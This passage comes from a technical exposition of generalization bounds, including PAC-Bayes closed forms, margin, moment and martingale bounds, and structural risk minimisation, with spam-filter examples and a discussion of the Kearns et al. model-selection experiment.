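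The extra term matters most for small samples. With 30 examples and δ = 0.1, ln(2√n) is 2.4 and ln(1/δ) is 2.3, so the extra term more than doubles the part of K that remains when the divergence is zero. Foong and colleagues tested how good PAC-Bayes certificates could be on artificial classification problems with 30 to 60 examples. They used meta-learning (training across many such problems) to tune the prior, the learning algorithm and the form of the bound. The resulting certificates were competitive with held-out certificates based on kl inversion, but held-out certificates based on the binomial tail were better still, even though setting aside examples hurts most when there are so few.

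### Five closed forms

García-Pérez and colleagues compare five formulas that approximate kl inversion. Three were already in use: the additive form, the quadratic form and the Tolstikhin–Seldin form, R̂ + 2K + √(2KR̂). The other two are new. One is

R ≤ R̂ + K + √(2KR̂)

and the other is the quadratic form with K(1 − R̂) in place of K.

The first new form is the quadratic form without K² under the root, so it is never higher than that form. It is also K lower than the Tolstikhin–Seldin form. At zero training error it gives K, whereas the two older forms give 2K. The extra factor of two came from the refined Pinsker inequality. At R̂ = 0, the integral for kl is at least ∫ x/x dx = R, but the refined inequality replaces the x in the denominator with R, its largest value, which reduces the integral to ∫ x/R dx = R/2.

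The new form avoids this loss by keeping x in the denominator. The slope of kl is at least 1 − R̂/x, and since x² ≥ 2R̂x − R̂², this is at least 1 − R̂/√(2R̂x − R̂²). Integrating gives

kl(R̂‖R) ≥ R − √(2RR̂ − R̂²)

and solving for R produces the formula. In 2005, Langford listed the Tolstikhin–Seldin form for a single predictor and, as a separate case, the limit K for zero mistakes. The new form covers both.

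For the second new form, García-Pérez and colleagues replace x(1 − x) with R(1 − R̂), which is valid because x is at most R and 1 − x is at most 1 − R̂. Compared with the refined Pinsker inequality, this multiplies K by 1 − R̂, a reduction of 1% at a training error of 1% and 30% at a training error of 30%.

The table gives the limits for the 20-rule filter, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. All rows use the union bound over the 2^20 settings.

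| Certificate | R̂ = 0 | R̂ = 0.01 | R̂ = 0.1 | R̂ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial tail | 0.0017 | 0.0164 | 0.1168 | 0.3249 |
| Exact kl inversion | 0.0017 | 0.0169 | 0.1183 | 0.3270 |
| R̂ + K + √(2KR̂) | 0.0017 | 0.0175 | 0.1200 | 0.3335 |
| Quadratic form with K(1 − R̂) | 0.0034 | 0.0177 | 0.1190 | 0.3278 |
| Quadratic form | 0.0034 | 0.0177 | 0.1201 | 0.3335 |
| Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.0034 | 0.0192 | 0.1217 | 0.3352 |
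| Additive form | 0.0290 | 0.0390 | 0.1290 | 0.3290 |

For this filter, the first new form is the lowest of the five up to a training error of about 2.4%, and the second new form is the lowest from there to 36%. The additive form is the lowest between 36% and 61%, where x(1 − x) is close to 1/4. Above 61%, the second new form is the lowest again.

A larger K favours the additive form. The first new form is below it only when √R̂ + √(K/2) is less than 1/2. With K = 0.1, this happens when the training error is below 7.6%, and the additive form is the lowest of the five from there up to 74%. García-Pérez and colleagues compare the forms over the whole range of K and R̂ and find that the additive form is lowest over the largest area. The two new forms are lowest over the rest, so the quadratic and Tolstikhin–Seldin forms are never the best choice when the kl inequality is available.

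The proof of the relative-deviation theorem for infinite classes does not use kl, so we cannot simply drop the K² or multiply K by 1 − R̂ in a certificate based on VC dimension.

*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) also uses an older form where a better one exists. It bounds the true risk of a single predictor drawn from the posterior, and replaces the divergence with ln(Q(h)/P(h)) for that predictor. Because it uses the Tolstikhin–Seldin form, its limit at zero training error is 2K.

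### When a closed form is still useful

To report a final number, there is little reason to use anything but exact inversion, which takes a computer a negligible amount of time. Even planning a sample size does not require a closed form. To certify a risk of U at an expected training error of R̂, one needs

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/kl(R̂‖U)

For the 20-rule filter, certifying 1.5% at a training error of 1% takes about 17,600 emails.

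Closed forms are useful for seeing how a limit depends on its inputs. The change from a 1/n rate to a 1/√n rate is obvious from K + √(2KR̂), but not from kl(R̂‖R) ≤ K. They can also make it possible to find the best posterior. The straight-line limits that lie above the quadratic form are convenient for this. Written with a parameter λ between 0 and 2, they are

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q)/(1 − λ/2) + K/(λ(1 − λ/2))

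For a fixed λ, the posterior that minimises the right-hand side gives each predictor a weight proportional to P(h)e^(−λnR̂(h)). Seldin describes an algorithm that alternates between computing this posterior and choosing the best λ for it, lowering the limit at each step.

The other common use is training by gradient descent, which requires the derivative of the certificate. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) replaces kl inversion during optimisation with the lower of two explicit limits, one of which is the additive form. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) optimises McAllester's bound and then computes the final certificate by kl inversion. Using one bound for training and another for the certificate is valid because the theorem holds for every posterior.

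García-Pérez and colleagues show that gradients do not strictly require a closed form either. If U is the exact kl limit, differentiating kl(R̂‖U) = K gives

dU/dK = U(1 − U)/(U − R̂)

dU/dR̂ = (dU/dK) · ln(U(1 − R̂)/(R̂(1 − U)))

A program can find U by bisection and then substitute it into these expressions. Germain and colleagues used a similar method in 2009, but later researchers seem to have overlooked it.

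In training, the ratio of dU/dK to dU/dR̂ determines how much extra training error is worth accepting for a smaller K. At R̂ = 0.01 and K = 0.001686, this ratio is 1.88 for the exact limit, 2.11 for the first new form and 2.29 for the quadratic form. Training on the quadratic form would therefore put too much weight on keeping the posterior close to the prior, even though its limit is only 0.0008 too high.

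## What each version assumes about the loss and the data

The spam-filter figures so far assume 0-1 loss and independent emails. In practice, a filter may output a probability instead of a label, blocking an invoice may do more harm than letting an advertisement through, and spam often arrives in campaigns of near-identical messages. Some certificates can be extended to these cases with just an extra factor, while others need a new proof.

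The table lists what each version requires, using B for the largest value the loss can take. Two of the versions are new to this section. *Empirical Bernstein bounds* use the variance of the training losses, and *moment-based bounds* use a limit on the mean of some power of the loss, such as its square.

| Version | Range of the loss | Complexity measure | Independence | To fix before seeing the data | To know beforehand |
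|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, finite class | 0 to B | Log of class size | Can be relaxed | Class, loss, δ | B |
| VC relative deviation | 0 or 1 | Labelings of 2n points | Required | Class, loss, δ | Growth function or VC dimension |
| kl inversion, finite class | 0 to B, divided by B | Log of class size | Can be relaxed | Class, loss, δ | B |
| PAC-Bayes | 0 to B, divided by B | KL divergence from the prior | Can be relaxed | Prior, loss, δ | B |
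| Empirical Bernstein, finite class | 0 to B | Log of class size | Can be relaxed | Class, loss, δ | B |
| Moment-based | 0 upwards, no limit | Labelings by thresholded losses | Required | Class, loss, δ, choice of power | A limit on the true moment |

The quadratic form for a finite class follows from the kl bound and has the same requirements. The proof requires independence where it swaps real examples with ghost examples.

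### Losses between 0 and B

Suppose the team counts a missed spam message as a loss of 1 and a blocked legitimate email as a loss of 10, so B = 10. Any loss ℓ between 0 and B satisfies ℓ² ≤ Bℓ. Its variance is at most the mean of ℓ², and therefore at most BR. As with 0-1 loss, if a predictor's risk is small, the variance of its loss is small too. *New Approaches to Statistical Learning Theory* (Bousquet, 2003) gives this as the main reason for measuring the complexity of only the low-error predictors rather than the whole class.

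For a finite class, we can divide the loss by B, apply the quadratic form and multiply the result by B:

R ≤ R̂ + BK + √(B²K² + 2BKR̂)

If the 20-rule filter has a mean training loss of 0.05 on 10,000 emails, the quadratic form gives a limit of 0.111. The additive margin also grows tenfold, to 0.290, so the additive limit is 0.340. The two forms now cross at a certified value of B/4, which is 2.5 here.

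For an infinite class, the proof of the relative-deviation theorem does not carry over directly. It counts labelings, but filters that output probabilities can produce infinitely many different lists of losses on the same emails. One way around this is to threshold the loss. For any cut-off t, whether ℓ exceeds t is a yes-or-no matter, so it defines a 0-1 loss. The mean of a non-negative loss is the integral of its tail probabilities:

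R = ∫ P(ℓ > t) dt, from t = 0 to t = B

The same formula gives R̂ if we use training frequencies instead of probabilities. Now apply the relative-deviation theorem to all pairs of a predictor and a cut-off at once. Let K = 2(ln S(2n) + ln(4/δ))/n, where S counts the labelings that these thresholded losses produce. At each t, the probability exceeds the frequency by at most √(2K P(ℓ > t)). Integrating over t and using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

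R − R̂ ≤ ∫ √(2K P(ℓ > t)) dt ≤ √(2KBR)

Solving for R gives the same quadratic form as for a finite class, again with B as a factor. The VC dimension of the thresholded losses is called the *pseudo-dimension* of the original losses.

A *covering number* can replace the count of labelings. It is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within a chosen distance of one of them at all the sample points. The union bound then applies to this finite list, and the resulting bound has to allow for the chosen distance.

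### Margins

Margin bounds apply covering numbers to classifiers that compute a score. Suppose a filter flags an email x when its score h(x) is positive, and let y be +1 for spam and −1 otherwise. The *margin* yh(x) is positive when the filter is right, and large when it is right and the score is far from zero. For a chosen ρ > 0, the *margin loss* R̂^ρ is the fraction of training emails with a margin below ρ, including any that the filter classifies correctly.

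Cortes, Mohri and Suresh (2020), in *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds*, prove that

P(some h in H has R(h) − R̂^ρ(h) > ε√R(h)) ≤ 4 E[N] e^(−nε²/4)

N is the number of functions needed to cover the scores, cut off at ±ρ, to within ρ/2 on 2n random points. The quadratic form follows, with R̂^ρ in place of R̂ and K = 2(ln E[N] + ln(4/δ))/n. (Their corollaries have ln(1/δ), which omits the leading factor of 4.) They note that Bartlett stated a version of this theorem without proof in 1998.

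The cover works because of the gap between 0 and ρ. If a filter misclassifies an email, the nearest function in the cover has a margin of at most about ρ/2 on it. If that function has a margin below ρ/2, the filter's own margin is below ρ. The covering function's error rate, counted at the threshold ρ/2, therefore lies between the filter's 0-1 error and its margin loss, and the proof for 0-1 loss can treat the cover as a finite class.

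A larger ρ makes the cover smaller but increases the margin loss. In the quadratic form, the complexity term is multiplied by the margin loss under the root, so a small margin loss partly offsets the greater complexity that comes with a smaller ρ. The bound holds for a ρ chosen beforehand or, with an extra iterated logarithm, for all values of ρ at once.

For linear and kernel classifiers, margin bounds need not depend on the number of features, which can be infinite, but their explicit constants are large. Cortes, Mohri and Suresh bound the covering number using the *fat-shattering dimension*, a version of the VC dimension that requires scores to clear a reference level by a set amount. If this dimension is 20 and n = 10,000, their limit on the logarithm of the covering number is about 6,960. For a class with VC dimension 20, the corresponding limit on the logarithm of the number of labelings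 is 158. With the larger figure, the certificate is above 1 even if every training email has a margin of at least ρ.

### Localised Rademacher complexity

Counts of labelings and worst-case covering numbers do not depend on the actual distribution of emails. *Rademacher complexity* does, because it measures how well the losses in a class can match random noise on the training examples. Each example is given a random sign, +1 or −1, and each predictor's losses are multiplied by the signs and averaged. The complexity is the largest such average in the class, averaged over the random signs, so it is high for a class that can fit any pattern.

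Over the whole class, this measure cannot give a rate better than 1/√n, because the class includes predictors with high risk that no sensible algorithm would return. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2004) therefore computes it only for predictors with risk at most r. The complexity shrinks with r, and the bound uses the value r* at which the complexity equals r, or an upper estimate of r*. For a class with VC dimension d, r* is of order d ln(n/d)/n, the same rate as before.

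They also give a version with an estimate r̂* that one can compute from the data. For losses between 0 and 1, one case of it is

R ≤ 2R̂ + 12r̂* + 21x/n for every h in H

with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−x). To find r̂*, one starts from a large r and repeatedly replaces it with the complexity at r. This converges fast: if the answer is 0.01 and the starting value is 1, ten rounds come within 0.5% of it. For 0-1 loss, each evaluation requires minimising a weighted training error many times, which is practical only for some classes.

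The constants are again a problem. By definition, r̂* is at least 13x/n (and the theorem behind this corollary requires 31x/n). With 10,000 emails and a total failure probability of 0.05, the smaller constant puts the limit at 0.072 for a filter with no training mistakes, before adding any complexity. The quadratic form for the 20-rule filter gives 0.0034. Bousquet advises against using such bounds to predict the actual error, because of their "prohibitive constants", and recommends using them to find out which quantities affect learning.

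### Using the sample variance

The inequality "variance ≤ BR" can be very loose. The constant loss of 0.3 mentioned earlier has zero variance, but the quadratic form still allows for a variance of up to 0.3.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, estimate the variance from the training losses. Let V̂ be the sample variance, which is the sum of (ℓᵢ − R̂)² divided by n − 1. For a finite class and a loss between 0 and 1, their inequality and the union bound give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

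R ≤ R̂ + √(2V̂L/n) + 7L/(3(n − 1)) for every h in H, where L = ln(2|H|/δ)

The proof applies Bernstein's inequality with the true variance, then uses a second inequality to bound how far the true standard deviation can exceed the sample one. Each inequality gets half of δ, which is why there is a 2 inside the logarithm. Bernstein's inequality contributes 1/3 to the constant 7/3, and replacing the true standard deviation contributes the remaining 2.

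For the 20-rule class, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limits are as follows.

| Training losses | V̂ | Additive | Quadratic | Exact kl | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on every email | 0 | 0.3290 | 0.3335 | 0.3270 | 0.3041 |
| 0-1 loss, 30% mistakes | 0.21 | 0.3290 | 0.3335 | 0.3270 | 0.3312 |
| 0-1 loss, 1% mistakes | 0.0099 | 0.0390 | 0.0177 | 0.0169 | 0.0200 |

The empirical Bernstein margin is less than a sixth of any other for the constant loss, but it is never the smallest for 0-1 loss. The mean of a 0-1 loss already determines its variance, so estimating the variance separately only increases the bound.

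Tolstikhin and Seldin (2013) combined the same idea with PAC-Bayes in *PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality*. They found their bound much tighter than the PAC-Bayes kl bound when the empirical variance was far below the empirical loss, and comparable otherwise.

The same issue arises in *conformal risk control*, a method that tunes a cut-off on calibration data so that the expected loss stays below a target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) studies a choice among m cut-offs when raising the cut-off may increase or decrease the loss. They assume the highest cut-off meets the target. Using Hoeffding's inequality, they show that with 100 cut-offs and 10,000 examples, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most 0.0178B. They note that this bound is conservative for losses with low variance and develop alternatives based on the empirical variance.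 Their guarantee holds on average over samples, so it gives no confidence level for a particular cut-off.

### Losses without an upper limit

Every bound so far needs a known B. Suppose a filter's loss is zero except on one email in a million, where it is a billion. Its true risk is 1,000. But 99% of samples of 10,000 emails contain no such email, so R̂ and V̂ are both zero. Any certificate with 95% confidence must therefore give at least 1,000 when all the training losses are zero. Since we could replace the billion with any larger number, no finite limit is high enough in every case. Vapnik notes that a bound for unbounded losses needs further information about the loss functions or the distribution.

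The usual loss for predicted probabilities is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. It has no upper limit, since p can be arbitrarily close to zero. Changing the predictor can limit it. If a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens mixes 1% of the uniform distribution into each prediction, its loss on any token is at most ln(5,000,000), about 15.4. The mixing adds at most about 0.01 to the loss on any token.

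The alternative is to assume a limit on a moment. Write M_α for the mean of ℓ^α. For α > 2 and losses with pseudo-dimension d, Cortes and colleagues proved in 2013 that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + 2Λ (M_α)^(1/α) √((d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ))/n) for every h in H

where Λ = 2^(−2/α) (α/(α − 2))^((α−1)/α). They apply the relative-deviation theorem to thresholded losses, as above, but now have to integrate over all t > 0. At large t they use Markov's inequality, which limits P(ℓ > t) to M_α/t^α.

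With d = 20, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.303 times the fourth root of M₄. As α falls towards 2, the constant Λ grows without limit, so α = 2 requires a separate theorem with an extra logarithmic factor, which gives a margin of 0.458√M₂ in the same example. When α is below 2, the margin shrinks more slowly as n grows, at the rate n^(−(α−1)/α). Halving it then takes about 8 times as many examples at α = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as many at α = 1.1.

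M_α is the true moment, so an upper limit on it has to come from outside the data. In the example with the billion, 99% of samples have all their sample moments equal to zero. Cortes, Mohri and Suresh later replaced the count of labelings with covering numbers or Rademacher complexity, but their bounds still assume a finite moment.

Vapnik states his certificate in a multiplicative form. He assumes that (M_α)^(1/α) is at most τR for every predictor, with a known constant τ. Substituting this into the bound above for α = 4 gives

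R ≤ R̂/(1 − 0.303τ)

for the same d, n and δ (his own constants differ slightly). With τ = 2, the true risk is at most 2.5 times the training loss. With τ above 3.3, there is no limit. The assumption excludes rare huge losses, but it also excludes good classifiers. For 0-1 loss, M₄ equals R, so a filter with an error rate of 1% needs τ = 0.01^(−3/4), or about 32.

Cortes and colleagues obtained the same bounds as Vapnik up to constant factors, but they doubt his proofs. For α up to 2, they object that one statement in his 1998 book does not follow from the assumption he cites, because the integral in the statement covers only part of the domain and is therefore smaller. His 2006 book uses Lagrange's method instead, and they could not justify some of the steps "even with our best efforts". They make similar objections for α > 2. Their own proofs use Hölder's inequality for α up to 2 and the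 Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for α > 2, so the bounds no longer depend on Vapnik's arguments.

### The Bernstein condition is about something else

Papers on fast learning rates often assume a *Bernstein condition*, which resembles the inequality "variance ≤ BR" but concerns the *excess loss*. This is the loss of a predictor h minus the loss of the best predictor h* on the same example. The condition requires a constant C such that, for every h in the class,

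variance of (ℓ_h − ℓ_h*) ≤ C(R(h) − R(h*))

The excess loss can be negative, so a bounded loss does not guarantee this. Suppose h and h* disagree on 10% of emails, and h* is right on 75% of those. The mean excess loss is 0.05 and its variance is just under 0.1, so C = 2 is enough for this pair. If h* is right on only 50.5% of them, the mean is 0.001 and the variance is still about 0.1, so C must be about 100.

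This condition leads to the rates near 1/n that Massart and Nédélec proved under limits on label noise. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) quotes a result of this kind from Alquier for bounded losses. For a posterior with exponential weights, as in Seldin's algorithm, the mean excess risk is at most twice the smallest possible sum of excess training loss and C·KL/n, averaged over samples.

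For some losses, one can prove the condition in advance. Bartlett and colleagues give squared loss as an example, if the class is convex and the errors are at most 1. For 0-1 loss, the condition depends on how noisy the labels are, which one usually can't tell from a sample with one label per email. The best predictor h* is also unknown.

For the same reason, even a known C would not give a certificate for R. The numerical limits can also be poor. In Bartlett and colleagues' bound for squared loss, the complexity radius has a coefficient of 705, so the radius must be below about 0.0014 for the limit on excess risk to be under 1. They attribute the 705 to their method of proof and expect further work to reduce it considerably.

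### Dependent examples

The proof for a finite class needs independence only to separate its n factors, and a weaker condition is enough for that. With the examples in order, let ℓ_t be the loss of a fixed predictor on example t, and let m_t be the expected value of ℓ_t given all the earlier examples. The differences m_t − ℓ_t then have mean zero given the past, so they are called *martingale differences*. The proof bounds the last factor given the earlier examples, then the one before it, and so on, instead of separating all the factors at once.

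For losses between 0 and 1, the inequality behind the multiplicative Chernoff bound still applies to each factor. Write R̄ for the average of the m_t. For any fixed λ between 0 and 2, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R̄(h) ≤ R̂(h)/(1 − λ/2) + K/(λ(1 − λ/2)) for every h in H

These are the same straight-line limits as for independent data, but R̄ now varies with the sample, so choosing the best λ after seeing the data requires a correction. If the team fixes λ = 0.44 in advance and the 20-rule filter has a training error of 1%, the limit is 0.0177, as before. If the training error is 10%, the limit is 0.133 instead of 0.120. Allowing a choice among ten values of λ adds only 0.0002 to K. *Freedman's inequality* (1975) is the martingale version of Bernstein's inequality and uses the variance of each loss given the past.

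The certificate now limits R̄, which can be much lower than the risk on new data. Suppose the 10,000 emails come from 1,000 independent campaigns, each sending ten identical copies, and the filter makes no mistakes. Once it has classified the first copy correctly, its expected loss on the other nine is zero, so R̄ is a tenth of its risk R on a new campaign. With λ = 1, the martingale certificate gives R̄ ≤ 0.0034, so R ≤ 0.034. Treating each campaign as one example, with n = 1,000, gives the same limit. Applying the i.i.d. certificate to the 10,000 emails would wrongly give R ≤ 0.0034.

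Language models present the same choice, because the tokens in a document depend on one another. A certificate based on independent documents must use the number of documents as n. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a Freedman-type inequality in which n is the number of tokens, which is far larger. The inequality replaces the unknown conditional variances with a quantity computed from the losses. The certified risk is the expected loss on the next token, averaged over the contexts in the training data. The certificate therefore covers alternative continuations of those contexts, but does not limit the loss on new documents.

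The martingale argument needs a finite class or a prior. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) adapts the ghost sample to data that depend on the learner's past actions. In each round, the environment produces two examples, and a fair coin decides which one the learner sees and which one serves as the ghost. The paper assumes that, given the learner's history, swapping the two doesn't change their joint distribution. The gap between the losses on unseen and seen examples then depends on how much information the losses contain about the coin tosses.

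In general, the bound depends on the square root of this information. Under a Bernstein condition on the excess loss, the dependence is linear, which gives faster rates. But the bounds hold only on average over training runs, and the amount of information depends on the unknown data distribution, so they cannot certify the risk of a single run.

### A different distribution after training

*Importance weighting* corrects for a known change in distribution. Suppose newsletters make up 5% of the training emails but will make up 50% of next month's, and nothing else changes. Multiplying the loss by 10 on newsletters and by 0.53 on other emails makes its mean over the training distribution equal to next month's risk. For 0-1 loss, the weighted loss lies between 0 and 10, so the quadratic form applies with B = 10. A weighted training error of 5% gives a limit of 0.111, the same as in the example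 with unequal costs. Aldirawi and colleagues use this weighting to extend conformal risk control to distribution shift.

Weights often have no upper limit, and Cortes and colleagues cite this as a reason for developing moment-based bounds. Suppose an input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 during training, and its variance later rises to 1.5. The weight grows without limit in the tails, but its mean square is only 1.15. For a weighted 0-1 loss with pseudo-dimension 20 and 10,000 examples, the second-moment bound then gives a margin of 0.49. If the variance rises to 2 or more, the mean square is infinite, and so is the margin.

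The weights must be known or estimated, and estimating them adds errors that these certificates do not include. If next month's emails include a kind that never occurs under the training distribution, no finite weight can correct for it. If users start to report emails as spam that they used to accept, weights based only on the emails' content are also wrong.

If the change is unknown, one can only assume a limit on its size. If no event's probability changes by more than γ, the risk under 0-1 loss rises by at most γ. With γ = 0.02, a certificate of 0.0177 becomes 0.0377. One cannot confirm the value of γ from the training data, and it is especially hard to justify when spammers rewrite their messages in response to the filter.

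## Choosing between models with certificates

A spam team usually has several classes of filter to choose from. The lowest training error in a larger class is always at least as low as in any smaller class it contains, whether or not the larger class does better on new emails, so the team cannot choose a class by training error alone. A certificate adds a margin to the training error that grows with the class, so the team could compare classes by their certificates instead.

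### Structural risk minimisation

*Structural risk minimisation* is Vapnik's method for choosing a class by its certificate. Suppose the team has 1,000 on/off rules and must decide how many to use. The procedure has four steps.

1. Before seeing the data, fix nested classes H₁, H₂, and so on. Here H_k contains every filter that switches on at most k of the 1,000 rules.
2. Also beforehand, give each class a weight w_k, so that the weights sum to at most 1. The weights 1/(k(k + 1)) sum to exactly 1 over all k.
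3. Train a filter in each class and compute its certificate with δw_k in place of δ.
4. Return the filter with the smallest certificate.

Class k therefore has the complexity term

K_k = (ln|H_k| + ln(1/w_k) + ln(1/δ))/n

and the price of choosing between classes is the middle term, ln(1/w_k)/n. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and some invented training errors, three of the classes compare as follows.

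| Rules allowed | Training error | ln(1/w_k)/n | K_k | Additive form | Quadratic form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.0003 | 0.0036 | 0.0925 | 0.0730 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.0006 | 0.0105 | 0.0873 | 0.0461 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 0.0207 | 0.1096 | 0.0562 |

Both forms select the 20-rule limit. If the team had chosen that class in advance, the quadratic form would have given a bound of 0.0447, so comparing the classes added only 0.0014 to the bound.

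The winner's certificate stays valid because of the union bound. The probability that class k contains any filter whose certificate is false is at most δw_k, and these probabilities sum to at most δ over all classes. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate in every class is true, including the smallest. The company that published the lowest of 20 certificates went wrong by computing each one at the full δ.

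The weights have little effect on the result. Equal weights for all 1,000 classes would raise the winning certificate from 0.0461 to 0.0462, and weights of 2^(−k) would raise it to 0.0478. But the team cannot move weight to the 20-rule class after seeing the table. The argument also does not require nested classes, so the classes could instead be decision trees, linear filters and neural networks.

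One can also write the weights as code lengths. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use log₂ M bits, rounded up, to record which of M training configurations produced the final model. Each bit adds (ln 2)/n to K, so 16 configurations and 10,000 examples add about 0.0003.

In *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi show that the same device works with any error estimate that the true risk exceeds by ε with probability at most ce^(−2mε²), for some constants c and m. They add √(ln k/m) to the estimate for class k, which multiplies the bound on that class's failure probability by at most 1/k². The sum of 1/k² over all classes is below 2, so the bound on the total failure probability at most doubles.

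They also prove that if the algorithm minimises training error within each class, the selected predictor's risk, averaged over samples, is at most the smallest sum, over all classes, of the best risk in the class and the class's expected penalty, plus a small remainder of order 1/√m. Knowing the best class in advance would improve this guarantee by no more than order √(ln k/m). They warn, however, that penalties that hold for every distribution may be too conservative for the actual one, which would weaken the guarantee.

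### When the two forms disagree

The additive and quadratic forms can select different models from the same data. Suppose model A has K = 0.001 and a training error of 3%, while model B comes from a much richer class, with K = 0.01 and no training error. If n = 10,000 and we split δ = 0.05 equally between the models, A's class has about 550 members and B's about 7 × 10^41.

| Certificate | Model A | Model B | Selected |
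|---|---|---|---|
| Additive form | 0.052 | 0.071 | A |
| Quadratic form | 0.039 | 0.020 | B |
| Exact kl inversion | 0.038 | 0.010 | B |

Moving from A to B reduces training error by 0.030. Under the additive form, the margin grows by 0.048, so B has a higher upper limit on true risk than A. The quadratic margin grows by only 0.011, because at zero training error it equals 2K rather than √(K/2), so B has the lower limit under that form. B would keep this advantage until its training error rose to about 1.1%.

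A smaller upper limit does not by itself prove a smaller risk, since B's limit could be close to its true risk and A's far above its own. Here, though, applying the kl inequality in the other direction gives a lower limit of 0.023 on A's risk, which is above B's upper limit of 0.020. With a failure probability of 0.025 for each model in each direction, the total is 0.1. With 90% confidence, B is the better model and the additive form selects the worse one.

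### The intervals experiment

*An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997) tests a rule of the quadratic type on a problem where every true risk can be computed exactly. Inputs are random points between 0 and 1. The target function divides this range into 100 equal segments with alternating labels, and noise flips 20% of the training labels. Class d contains all functions with at most d changes of label, and its VC dimension is about d. For each d, a fast algorithm finds a function with the lowest possible training error. The remaining task is to choose d, which should be about 100.

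They compared three methods.

*Guaranteed Risk Minimization* is Vapnik's rule, in a simplified form that selects the d with the smallest value of

R̂ + (d/n)(1 + √(1 + R̂n/d))

Rissanen's *minimum description length* treats a function as a way to compress the labels. It selects the d that minimises the bits needed to describe where the function changes label plus the bits needed to list its mistakes. Per example, this total is H(d/n) + H(R̂), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

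*Hold-out validation* trains on 90% of the sample and selects the d whose function makes the fewest mistakes on the other 10%. (Kearns and colleagues call it cross-validation, though they use a single split.)

None of the three methods had the lowest true risk at every sample size. Up to just under 1,000 examples, the description-length rule did best, sometimes by a wide margin over Vapnik's rule. Between there and about 2,500 examples, Vapnik's rule did best, while the description-length rule's error stayed near 0.20. Above 2,500, the description-length rule's error fell quickly and all three methods performed about equally well. Hold-out validation was never the best, but it was always close to the best and clearly beat each of the other two methods where that method was weakest.

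The selected values of d explain these curves. Vapnik's rule chose too few label changes at first, approached 100 from below and stayed there from about 1,500 examples. For a long time, the description-length rule chose the simplest function with no training mistakes, and so fitted the noise. Such a function needs about 0.32n + 36 label changes, or 676 at n = 2,000. With 2,000 examples, describing this function takes about 0.92 bits per example, whereas describing the true function and its mistakes takes 1.01. With 4,000 examples the figures are 0.91 and 0.89, so the true function and its mistakes have the shorter description. Hold-out validation reached 100 sooner than Vapnik's rule but overshot somewhat and never settled.

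More noise prolonged the overfitting. With 40% of the labels flipped, the description-length rule had not recovered even at 15,000 examples.

Rescaling a penalty also failed to produce a rule that was good at all sample sizes. When Kearns and colleagues halved the penalty in Vapnik's rule, the rule found the structure sooner and had lower error on small samples. As the sample grew, it overfitted for a while and returned to 100 considerably more slowly than the description-length rule.

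### What the logarithm does to the ranking

The rule in this experiment leaves out a factor that the theory requires. Vapnik's original version, as Kearns and colleagues give it, has d(ln(2n/d) + 1) wherever the simplified rule has d. They found that this factor made the rule "uncompetitive" and ran their experiments without it.

In a rough calculation at n = 2,000, the best function with 100 label changes has a training error of about 0.2. Its value is 0.36 under the simplified rule and 0.75 under the rule with the logarithm. A constant function, which gives every input the same label, has a training error of about 0.5 and almost no penalty. The rule with the logarithm therefore selects a constant function, even though the sample is large enough for the simplified rule to find all 100 segments. The rule with the logarithm would need about 5,000 examples to select the 100-segment function.

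Even that version is not a certificate, because neither formula contains δ and the margin is half the one in the quadratic form for infinite classes. A valid certificate with δ = 0.05 would need at least about 15,000 examples to rank the 100-segment function above the constant one.

Without the logarithm, the simplified rule is no longer a guaranteed upper limit on the risk. At zero training error it gives 2d/n, but the lower bounds for proper learners rule out a uniform certificate of order d/n for every class of VC dimension d. The value 0.36 may well be close to the risk on noisy labels in this experiment, but no theorem guarantees that the risk is below it.

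### A handicap of all penalty rules

Kearns and colleagues suspected that better constants would not solve the problem, and they proved this for *penalty-based* rules, which select the class that minimises some function G(R̂, d/n) that increases in both arguments. For every sample size n, there are two learning problems such that any penalty-based rule does badly on at least one of them, with an expected risk that exceeds the lowest achievable risk by a constant that does not shrink with n. Hold-out validation does well on both problems.

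The first problem uses the classes of interval functions from the experiment, but with a constant true function and noisy labels. Training error falls steadily as d grows, but each added label change fits only noise, so the best choice is d = 0.

The second problem uses *parity functions*, which report whether the number of ones among certain bits of the input is odd. Class d contains the parities of bits chosen from the first d, the true function is the parity of the first n/2 bits, and there is no noise. Any class that lacks the last of these bits predicts no better than a coin toss. Once d reaches n/2, both the training error and the true risk drop to zero. (The construction also includes one frequent input on which all the functions agree, which brings the error of a wrong parity below 1/4.)

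To do well on the parity problem, a rule must select some d of at least n/2, so the score at that d must be no higher than the score of any smaller class. In the interval problem, the training error for small d is at least as high as in the parity problem, so the same rule's scores are at least as high. At n/2 and above, the training error is zero, so the score is no higher than in the parity problem. The rule therefore cannot select a small d, and it fits the noise. The proof allows for an excess risk of almost 1/8.

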